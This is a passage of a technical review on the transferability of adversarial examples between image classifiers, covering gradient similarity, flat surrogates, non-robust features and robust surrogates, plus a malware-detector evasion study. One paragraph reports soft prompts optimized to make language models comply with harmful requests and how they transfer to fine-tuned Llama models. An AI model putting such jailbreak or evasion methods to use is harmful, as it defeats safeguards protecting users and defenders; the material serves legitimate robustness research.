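They set $\sigma$ to 15 on the 0–255 scale. For both pairs of models they examined, the averaged gradient was more similar to the victim's gradient than the plain gradient was, and the similarity increased as they averaged over more copies. Averaging also raised the success rate of DenseNet-121 examples tested on ResNet-152 from 50.1% to 80.6%, at a budget of 15/255 and with 100 gradient computations per image in both cases.

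They also split one image's gradient on a ResNet-34 into the averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it. A small perturbation in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small perturbation along the averaged direction also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large one along the remainder did not. This is only one image, but its gradient has the component the theory requires, one that fools the surrogate but not the victim.

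### One step or many

The early evidence on transfer favoured one-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that iterative attacks on ImageNet models transferred somewhat less well than one-step attacks, and recommended one-step attacks to attackers who can't see the victim model. Since iterative attacks do better on the surrogate, their weaker transfer looked like overfitting in the strict sense.

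Wu and colleagues found the opposite for most pairs of models. At a budget of 15/255, five-step attacks fooled the victim more often than one-step attacks whenever the surrogate was a ResNet or a DenseNet. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, the success rate on DenseNet-161 rose from 38.5% with one step to 73.6% with five. One-step attacks did better only when the surrogate was a VGG network and the victim was not. Examples made on VGG13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 19.1% of images with one step and 15.9% with five.

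Even that exception may depend on the settings. In another experiment at the same budget, Wu and colleagues took 100 smaller steps, and the VGG13 examples fooled DenseNet-121 on 24.1% of images. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13 on 58.7% of images with five steps and 62.2% with 100. The two experiments used different random samples of images, so this small difference may be noise, but taking 20 times as many steps clearly did not make the rate fall sharply.

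Other attacks do get worse with more steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, extra iterations hurt MI-FGSM but helped VMI-FGSM. Bumps would explain the difference, since VMI-FGSM flattens them by averaging over nearby images. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) also reports that attacks with small steps start well against defended victims and then tend to overfit.

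Iterative attacks often use less of the perturbation budget than FGSM does, which confounds the comparison between one step and many. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that budget use matters even for one-step attacks. Using half the budget for a random start and the other half for the gradient step made the examples transfer much less, although the attack still computed only one gradient.

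At 16/256, the single-step examples built on Inception v4 also caused more errors on that model (70.5% of images) than on Inception v3 (42.6%), counting images that the models already got wrong. An attack that takes only one step can't overfit through repeated steps, so at least some of this gap has another cause.

### Undertrained surrogates

If the surrogate's bumps are the problem, examples made on a surrogate with fewer bumps should transfer better. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved a copy of each surrogate after every epoch (a pass through the training data) and attacked the copies. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), I-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 lowered the average accuracy of five victims to 25%. Examples from the most effective intermediate copy lowered it to 3%, even though that copy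 was a worse classifier than the fully trained model.

Early stopping normally prevents the surrogate from overfitting its own training images, which is only indirectly linked to the attack overfitting the surrogate. A surrogate that has fitted its images too closely may have a bumpier loss, which gives the attacker more to overfit.

Miller and Vosoughi have some evidence for that link. They estimated how sharply each surrogate's loss curves around test images, and for four of the five architectures the curvature reached a local low at about the epoch at which attacks transferred best. The exception, MobileNetV2, also gained least from undertraining. Momentum is supposed to carry an attack past local peaks, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, had a larger advantage over it at epochs with more curvature (average correlation 0.86).

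Gradient similarity explains the improvement less well. It jumped after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but in many cases it hardly fell afterwards, even though transfer got worse. A regression on similarity and curvature accounted for 68% of the variation in the victims' accuracy, but it also included a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, so the two properties explain only part of that 68%.

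### Flat surrogates

Undertraining the surrogate raises the success rate much less at a small budget on ImageNet. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, attacked ten victim models at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Stopping the surrogate's training early raised the average success rate from 17.8% to 20.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised it from 56.1% to 70.2%.

Gubri and colleagues noticed that transfer peaked just after each scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The peak moved when they moved the cut and disappeared when they left the cut out. At each peak, the loss also became less sharp as a function of the model's weights. They concluded that ordinary training first reaches a fairly flat region of the loss and then sinks into a deep, narrow hole, where what the model has learned is too specific to transfer.

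So they trained surrogates to stay out of such holes, using SAM. Each training step first moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then updates the original weights with the gradient found there:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, \nabla L\left(w + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}\right)$$

People normally set $\rho$ to about 0.05. Gubri and colleagues used 0.3, which made the surrogates slightly less accurate on ImageNet but much better for transfer. At 4/255 the average success rate rose from 17.8% to 48.8%, and a variant of SAM reached 53.1%. If the examples fooled the surrogate nearly every time, that variant cut the gap from about 82 points to 47. Stronger weight decay, another standard remedy for overfitting, reduced transfer instead, so not every way of regularizing the surrogate helps.

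The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the same ten victims for three attacks on an ordinary surrogate and on the SAM one.

| Attack | 2/255, ordinary | 2/255, SAM | 4/255, ordinary | 4/255, SAM | 8/255, ordinary | 8/255, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 12.3 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 59.6 | 46.3 | 78.3 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 22.1 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 72.5 | 69.4 | 86.9 |
| LGV | 24.8 | 25.2 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

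The SAM surrogate more than doubled MI-FGSM's success even at 2/255. LGV did well with the ordinary surrogate but barely better with the SAM surrogate. Perhaps SAM and LGV remove the same weakness. Alternatively, Gubri and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of the paper that LGV may undo the effect of SAM, because it gets its collection of related surrogates by continuing with ordinary training.

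The earlier version also reports results for each victim at 4/255, using a SAM surrogate with $\rho$ = 0.4. Adversarial examples from this surrogate fooled another ResNet-50 on 85.7% of images, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary surrogate. The rate rose from 3.3% to 8.2% on the Swin-S transformer and from 1.8% to 4.0% on ViT-B. Flat training therefore removes most of the gap when the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate, but hardly any of it when the victim is a transformer.

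These results concern flatness in weight space, but the bumps in question are in image space. The two may be related, but SAM could also help by turning the surrogate's gradients towards the victim's, an effect Zhang, Hu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) examines image space directly. Fine-tuning a surrogate to agree with another model made its input gradients smaller on clean, noisy and adversarial images, and adversarial examples made on it transferred better. PGD doesn't search for flat regions, so the gain must have come from the change in the surrogate.

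### Attacks that look for flat regions

An attacker can also keep the surrogate and look for a better place on its loss surface. A narrow peak is likely to be the surrogate's own, while a broad plateau has a better chance of overlapping with high loss on the victim. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) builds this into the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \xi} L(x + \delta + n, y)$$

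The inner minimum finds the nearby change $n$ that most weakens the attack, and the outer maximum chooses a perturbation that still works after that change. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) measured the loss around examples from several attacks that had all fooled the surrogate. The less the loss varied nearby, the better the examples transferred. The loss around an example therefore helps predict whether it will transfer, even when it is already known to fool the surrogate.

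For years this was an observation without a theory, as *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) acknowledges. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supply a bound. They treat surrogates and victims as draws from two distributions of models, and define risk as an example's expected failure to fool a model. In outline, their result is

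$$\text{risk on victims} \;\le\; \text{average risk on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{discrepancy}$$

The sharpness term is small if the example sits in a flat region, and the discrepancy measures how much the two distributions differ in their vulnerabilities. Zheng and colleagues' attack reduces both by choosing surrogates with different vulnerabilities and finding a separate reverse perturbation for each.

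The discrepancy term is needed because the analogy with training is imperfect. Standard guarantees about test performance assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer victim don't satisfy this assumption, even if both learned from the same photographs. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift, and reducing overfitting doesn't remove it.

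A large gap can remain even when an attack uses several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues built examples on four convolutional networks together, which should reduce overfitting in the same way as adding training data. The examples fooled each of the four on at least 99.4% of images, but fooled four transformer-type victims on only 32.2% to 67.5%. The average gap was about 45 points. SVRE, a method that reduces the variance of the gradients across the surrogates, left the average success rate on those victims unchanged at 54%. If the remaining gap came from features peculiar to individual surrogates, reducing that variance should have helped.

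Flatness can also mislead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example. One is the largest drop in the surrogate's loss, and the other is $\xi$ times the largest gradient:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'} \left[L(x^{adv}) - L(x')\right] \qquad\qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \max_{x'} \|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

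An attack that seeks small gradients can stop on a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes. They call this deceptive flatness. To avoid it, they penalize a weighted sum of the two measures, and they report better transfer than six earlier attacks.

A small $\Psi_1$ rules out such slopes inside the neighbourhood. If the radius is an ℓ2 distance, the loss can't fall by more than $\xi$ times the largest gradient, so $\Psi_0 \le \Psi_1$. An attack can miss such slopes only because it checks a few sampled points instead of finding the true maximum, or because the slopes begin just outside the radius. Attackers do face this problem, but it comes from the search, not from the idea of flatness.

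### A malware detector

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) revives the old claim that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. The victim was a random forest of 200 decision trees that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign from 30 numerical features. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs. The best success rate on the forest was 52.89% for FGSM, a single-step attack, and 45.19% for PGD, an iterative one. The paper attributes the difference to PGD overfitting the surrogate.

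The two headline figures come from different budgets, 0.15 for FGSM and 0.20 for PGD, in units of each feature's standard deviation. FGSM also led at all eight budgets tested, but PGD's perturbations were on average 21.4% smaller in the ℓ2 norm. The paper gives the ratio of lengths at each budget, which allows a fairer comparison. The last column below compares PGD with FGSM at the budget where FGSM's perturbation would be equally long, using rates interpolated from the published ones.

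| Budget | FGSM success (%) | PGD success (%) | FGSM's lead at equal budget (points) | FGSM's lead at equal length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

Over the seven budgets from 0.02 to 0.20, matching the perturbations' lengths cuts FGSM's average lead from 6.3 points to 3.3, so about half the lead is associated with perturbation size. A random forest may be especially sensitive to size, because each tree compares features with fixed thresholds and FGSM pushes every feature as far as the budget allows.

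The other half could be overfitting, but then PGD should have done better than FGSM on the surrogate. Alevcan and colleagues don't list the surrogate's success rates, but they give a transfer score, which is the victim success rate divided by the surrogate success rate. Dividing the victim rates by these scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. That would mean PGD fitted the surrogate no better than FGSM did, but the figure may well be wrong, because a success rate that stays the same from a budget of 0.01 to 0.20 is implausible, and the text describes it as rising. Either way, the published numbers don't show overfitting.

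### Is there anything to overfit at a small budget?

This view has the most trouble explaining the gap at small budgets. Over a small enough step, any smooth loss is nearly linear. If it were exactly linear within the budget, the gradient would have the same signs everywhere, and ten steps of a tenth of the budget would add up to one FGSM step, so the extra steps could not overfit the surrogate. Yet *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a gap of 82 to 97 points on ImageNet at 4/255 for all seven of its attacks.

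A defender of this view can answer that 4/255 is not small enough. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 by pushing each image towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, either in one step or in several steps of 1/255. If the loss were linear, both methods would lower accuracy equally. The table gives the model's remaining accuracy in percent.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
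|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Several steps | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The difference is 7.5 points at 2/255 and almost 22 at 4/255. The one-step attack gains nothing between 4/255 and 8/255, so moving further in the original direction no longer helps by then. An ordinary network's loss can therefore curve a lot within a budget of 4/255.

Another result in the same paper helps the defender less. When the attack simply moved away from the true class, iterating left accuracy at 28.1% at 4/255, not much lower than with FGSM. That version seems oddly weak, though, since it left accuracy at 25.9% even at 16/255, where Dong and colleagues fooled an Inception v3 on every image in ten steps.

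Curvature on the surrogate shows that overfitting is possible at 4/255, but not that it causes the gap there. If overfitting were the cause, flattening the bumps should help about as much at small budgets as at large ones, but it helps less. In Gubri and colleagues' tests at 4/255, variance tuning, the averaging in VMI-FGSM, reached 24.9% on an ordinary surrogate, compared with 17.8% for the plain iterative attack. Wu and colleagues' averaging gained 30 points for some pairs at 15/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, the attack based on maximin expected flatness beat PGD on the victims by 43 points at 16/255 but by only 6 at 4/255.

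A defender of this view could still argue that the bumps are narrower than the budget and already distort the gradient at the original image. Even the first step would then point partly up a bump that only the surrogate has. This fits Wu and colleagues' split gradient and would explain why a flat surrogate helps at 2/255. But the defender would have to drop the claim that repeated steps cause the overfitting. The two models' gradients would differ from the start, as the gradient view holds, and bumps would be one reason why.

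An attacker could measure how much repeated steps contribute to the gap between surrogate and victim fooling rates by lowering the budget until FGSM and PGD produce nearly the same perturbation. Any gap that remains at that budget can't come from the extra steps.

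## The view that the two models rely on different features

Even the first step of an attack may not affect the victim, and bumps in the surrogate's loss are one reason. The two models may also recognize the same classes by different patterns, so that an attack that reverses the surrogate's patterns leaves the victim's intact. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the transfer of adversarial examples to patterns that models share. Patterns that only the surrogate uses could explain why so many examples fail to fool the victim.

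### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, even one that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns features. Formally, a feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, two averages describe it:

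$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \qquad\qquad U_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x + \delta)\right]$$

$U$ measures how well the feature predicts the label on clean images, and $U_\varepsilon$ measures how well it does so after the worst perturbation within the budget. For a robust feature, both are positive. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it so that it predicts the wrong class.

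Suppose an input consists of two numbers, A and B, with independent, normally distributed noise. In class +1, A averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and B averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.05. The two numbers predict the label equally well, each with a usefulness of 0.71. But if an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, A's usefulness falls only to 0.64, which makes A a robust feature, while B's falls to −0.71, which makes B a non-robust one.

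The most accurate classifier for these data outputs +1 whenever A + 20B is positive. Each weight is the feature's average divided by its variance, and B varies so little that it gets 20 times the weight of A. The classifier's input gradient and the attack therefore both point almost entirely along B. A second classifier with the same training would learn the same weights and make the same mistakes, so the theory in its simplest form predicts that adversarial examples fool both models equally often.

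### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people, to show that real images contain non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, used a small targeted attack to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabeled the altered image with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

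Only the perturbation connects such an image to its label. The new network still classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If perturbations merely exploited flaws in one network, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats and dogs.

A targeted attack might slightly change visible features, which would give the new network some ordinary information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment by always giving each class the same new label, so that every dog might be labeled a horse. A network that learned to classify images by the visible object would then get almost every clean image wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the new networks got 87.9% right in the first experiment and 64.4% in the second.

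They also trained five architectures on the second data set, using perturbations from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these perturbations were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Part of the gap may therefore depend on how readily the victim's architecture learns the features the surrogate uses. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and they differ in many other ways.

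### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that fool one network and deliberately don't transfer. The attack uses the network $f_0$ and an ensemble $\tilde f$ of separately trained copies, and changes the image to lower

$$L(f_0(x), t) + L(\tilde f(x), y)$$

The first term pushes $f_0$ towards the wrong class $t$, while the second keeps the ensemble on the right class $y$. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both sets of experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives the new network's percentage accuracy on clean test images.

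| New labels | Ordinary attack, Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary attack, Crawford and colleagues | Non-transferring attack, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3 | 62.0 | 11.3 |
| Fixed by the old label | 43.7 | 33.4 | 7.8 |

With random labels, the new network learned almost nothing from the non-transferring examples. The 7.8% score is harder to interpret. A network that learned only the visible objects would score close to zero, so the new network may have learned a little useful information. Crawford and colleagues accept that this can happen.

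The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain class information that other networks can use. Nakkiran's experiment shows that a perturbation can fool a network without containing much of this information, and Crawford and colleagues call an example of this kind an adversarial bug. Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist, since they claim that non-robust features cause adversarial examples but don't rule out other causes.

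So an example can fail to transfer either because it is a bug or because it relies on a feature that predicts the label but that the victim does not use. A new network could learn from such a feature but not from a bug.

Bugs are also more easily disrupted by changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples at 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them, as they had the training images. The attacked network still gave the attacker's chosen label for 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. It returned to the correct label on 85.7% of the non-transferring examples.

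### How common bugs are at each budget

Crawford and colleagues estimate how many of an attack's examples are bugs by testing them on four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points. They measure how far an example moves the copies' average output, then divide that by the typical distance between outputs for clean images from the two classes involved. A score near 0 means the example barely affected the copies, and a score of 1 means it changed their output as much as a real image of the other class would. The table gives the percentage of successful examples that scored below 0.1, for CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways.

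| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5 |

This score measures transfer, so it can't explain transfer by itself. The relabelling and cropping tests link low scores to something other than transfer. Given that link, the table suggests that the gap narrows as the budget grows because exploiting a bug usually takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a feature. An attack with a tiny budget therefore finds mostly bugs, while one with a larger budget can reverse features that the copies share.

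SAM seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust. The smallest perturbation that reversed the features averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, compared with 0.051 (13/255) after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss around bugs forms sharp, narrow dips. Having fewer bugs would help explain why attacks on SAM surrogates transferred so much better in Gubri and colleagues' tests, since those attacks have to use features sooner.

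Bugs can't explain the whole gap, however. At a budget of 8/255, they had almost disappeared between copies of the same architecture, but Yang and colleagues still found gaps of 9 to 22 points between different architectures on CIFAR-10. The attacks were different, so the comparison is loose, but one architecture may use features that another doesn't.

Other evidence suggests that the training images alone don't determine a network's features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a "robust" training set, meant to contain only robust features. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and trained a network on the new images in the ordinary way. Under attack at 3/255, it classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained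 network.

According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes this shortfall as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. It also questions how useful non-robust features are, since a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they are as useful as ordinary image features. Crawford and colleagues explain the shortfall differently. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful examples against the new network were bugs, so it had apparently learned non-robust features again, even from images meant to exclude them. If Crawford and colleagues are right, two networks can learn different features from the same photographs.

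### Same architecture, different training

Comparing ordinary models with adversarially trained ones is a good test of this view, because adversarial training penalizes the use of non-robust features. In the two-number example, suppose it leads a second classifier to ignore B and answer from A alone. For a typical input of class +1, with A = 1 and B = 0.05, the crossing budgets in the ℓ2 norm are:

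| Surrogate | Victim | Surrogate's crossing budget | Victim's crossing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.1 | 20 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 1 | 2 |

An attack on the ordinary classifier changes B almost exclusively, so it needs 200 times the budget to fool the robust one. An attack on the robust classifier changes A, which the ordinary classifier also uses, so it needs only twice the budget. Transfer from ordinary to robust models should therefore be very rare, while transfer from robust to ordinary models should be common, but only once the budget is large enough to change robust features.

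*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 against each other at a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD examples built on the ordinary model fooled the robust one on two of 500 images (0.4%), while those built on the robust model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. None of the other six attacks exceeded 2.2% from ordinary to robust or 6.4% from robust to ordinary. The gap between PGD's success rates on the surrogate and the victim was almost 100 points when the surrogate was the ordinary model but only 27 when it was the robust one, mainly because the robust model was itself hard to fool.

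Sharing a type of training therefore helped much more than sharing an architecture. Against the same robust ResNet-50, PGD examples from robust models with three other architectures succeeded 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. They succeeded about 17 times as often as examples from the ordinary ResNet-50, even though their surrogates were much harder to fool than that model.

The researchers also conclude that transfer among robust models comes more from shared sensitivity than from attack design, because PGD transferred about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer, with average victim success rates of 5.8% and 5.9%. But the design of the attack still matters, even between models with similar training. PGD fooled the surrogates 30.2% of the time and OPS only 10.9%, so OPS's success rate fell far less between surrogate and victim. At 16/255, OPS also did better on the victims, by 48.5% to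 37.2%.

Their tests on systems that answer questions about images match the two-number example most clearly. All the systems used the same language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and differed only in the image encoder, which was either the ordinary CLIP encoder or one of three adversarially trained versions of it. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Surrogate encoder | Victim encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 |
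|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Same model | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| CLIP | Robust | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robust | Same model | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| Robust | Another robust one | 8.2 | 30.7 |
| Robust | CLIP | 1.8 | 29.7 |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 barely changed the success rate of attacks from CLIP to the robust encoders, but it raised the success rate of attacks from the robust encoders to CLIP from about 2% to 30%. Between robust encoders, the gap between surrogate and victim success rates was only about 5 points at 4/255 and 4 points at 16/255. These encoders share an architecture and a starting point, which probably makes their features unusually similar, but CLIP shares both with them too.

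*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation large enough to disrupt the visible feature would then disrupt its parts as well, which would explain why attacks on robust features also affect ordinary models.

### When a robust surrogate helps

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and robust surrogates on a larger scale in *Defense That Attacks*, but only at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They built adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet photographs using four small architectures, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. They then tested the examples on eight larger architectures with both kinds of training. They report the victims' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer. The table also includes average accuracy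 on the clean photographs.

| Victims | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on examples from ordinary surrogates (%) | Accuracy on examples from robust surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| Robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

The robust victims started out less accurate, so it is fairer to compare the share of clean accuracy that each attack removed. Examples from ordinary surrogates removed 58% of the ordinary victims' accuracy but only 25% of the robust victims'. Examples from robust surrogates removed 66% of the ordinary victims' accuracy and 80% of the robust victims'.

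Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. They mapped the pixels that most influenced two versions of DenseNet121 on a photograph of an ostrich. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the view that the two models rely on different features, although one photograph is only an illustration.

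Awad and colleagues trained their robust models with a budget of only 2/255 and attacked them with eight times that, so these models are closer to the slightly robust surrogates that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found to transfer best than to the strongest defences. Architecture still mattered. Examples from a robust DenseNet121 left a robust DenseNet201 with 6.9% accuracy, while those from a robust vision transformer left it with 25.1%. But even that transformer was a better surrogate than an ordinary DenseNet121, whose examples left the same model with 46.6% accuracy.

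At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary victims. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a robust one lowered the success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, fell from 49.4% to 18.0%. Against a strongly defended Swin-L, the same change raised GHOST's success rate from 0.5% to 8.2%.

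The difference in budget could explain why the two studies disagree. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attacks needed about 13/255 to reverse an adversarially trained network's features. If ImageNet is similar, a budget of 16/255 is enough and 4/255 usually isn't, so an attack on a robust surrogate at the smaller budget has little effect on any model. Djilani and colleagues also used more strongly defended surrogates, which would make the problem worse.

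The fall in LGV's success rate from 87.4% to 2.2% against a defence from 2020 also fits the feature view. A strong direct attack at the same budget still fooled the 2020 models 43% to 51% of the time, so the victim's robustness alone doesn't explain LGV's low rate. LGV was also the main exception when Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates. It still fooled the ordinary victim 81.3% of the time and hardly improved against robust ones. They suspect that the extra training LGV uses to create its related models makes the surrogate less robust. If so, the surrogate went back to using ordinary features, which would explain both results.

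One defended victim combined a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for robustness to direct attacks, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than older, simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model shared weaknesses with the attackers' ordinary surrogates.

### Attacks on internal representations

"Features" can also mean the numbers inside a network, and two networks can store the same information in very different ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on inputs can transfer between such networks, but attacks on the internal numbers usually can't.

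Their proof uses a network that computes an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and combines them with weights $w$. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to match:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) \qquad\qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any adversarial image affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second averages zero. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first, or 3.5% if $H$ is 512.

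Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s they trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Perturbations of the image fooled other networks almost as often as the networks they were built on. Perturbations of internal layers rarely worked on other networks, although those at the first layer sometimes did. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, even the smallest is about 64/255, so the experiment doesn't show how well image attacks transfer at small budgets.

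Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They optimized "soft prompts", lists of numbers that enter a model in place of words, to make the model comply with harmful requests. The prompts mostly failed on independently developed models but often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, whose internal representations had cosine similarities above 0.9.

The gap can exist only if the two models respond differently to the same images. PGD, FIA and the other transfer attacks all change the image, even if some use a middle layer to choose the change, so two networks that differed only in how they stored the same features would have no gap. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, so their definition already applies wherever the network stores the result.

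### What features add to gradient similarity

If a classifier adds up features with weights $w_f$, its input gradient is

$$g(x) = \sum_f w_f \nabla f(x)$$

Two models that use different features, or weight the same ones differently, therefore usually have different gradients. In the two-number example, the cosine similarity between the ordinary and robust classifiers' gradients is 0.05.

The large difference between the two directions of transfer is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' gradient analysis, even though the cosine is the same in both, because the analysis also includes the victim's margin and the length of its gradient. The ordinary classifier has a gradient of length 20 and a margin of 2, and the robust one has a gradient of length 1 and a margin of 1. The formula therefore gives a crossing budget of 1/(0.05 × 1) = 20 when the robust classifier is the victim and 2/(0.05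 × 20) = 2 when the ordinary one is, matching the table.

Measured gradients also fit the feature view's prediction. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that those of robust victims were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. So for models with different training, the feature view explains why the gradients differ but adds little to what the gradients already predict about transfer.

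For two ordinary models, the feature view does add something, because a low gradient similarity can have more than one cause. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length $a$, which comes from common features, and a private part of length $b$, which comes from bugs. If the private parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

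A cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients, typical of ordinary ImageNet models, would require each gradient's private component to be seven times as long as the shared component. Models that use exactly the same features could then have nearly perpendicular gradients, as would models with few features in common.

Relabelling can separate these cases, though comparing gradients can't. One could train a new ResNet-50 on examples that fool an existing ResNet-50 at 4/255 but not a vision transformer, labelled with the existing ResNet-50's wrong answers. If the new model learned to classify clean photographs, the examples must contain real features that the transformer doesn't use. If it learned nothing, they are probably bugs. Nakkiran's result doesn't settle this, because he explicitly designed his attack to avoid transfer, whereas ordinary attacks often fail to transfer without being designed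 that way.

Features should also influence which wrong class the victim outputs. If a targeted attack adds the features of an airliner, a victim that uses those features should classify the image as an airliner. In the targeted tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD never made any of the three ordinary victims output the chosen class, so nothing it added to those photographs counted as strong evidence for that class in those models.

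## Evidence that separates the explanations

All four views could be true of a single adversarial example because they describe different stages of the same process. The two models' gradients can differ because the models rely on different features or because the surrogate's loss is bumpy, and that difference leaves a region of inputs that only the surrogate misclassifies.

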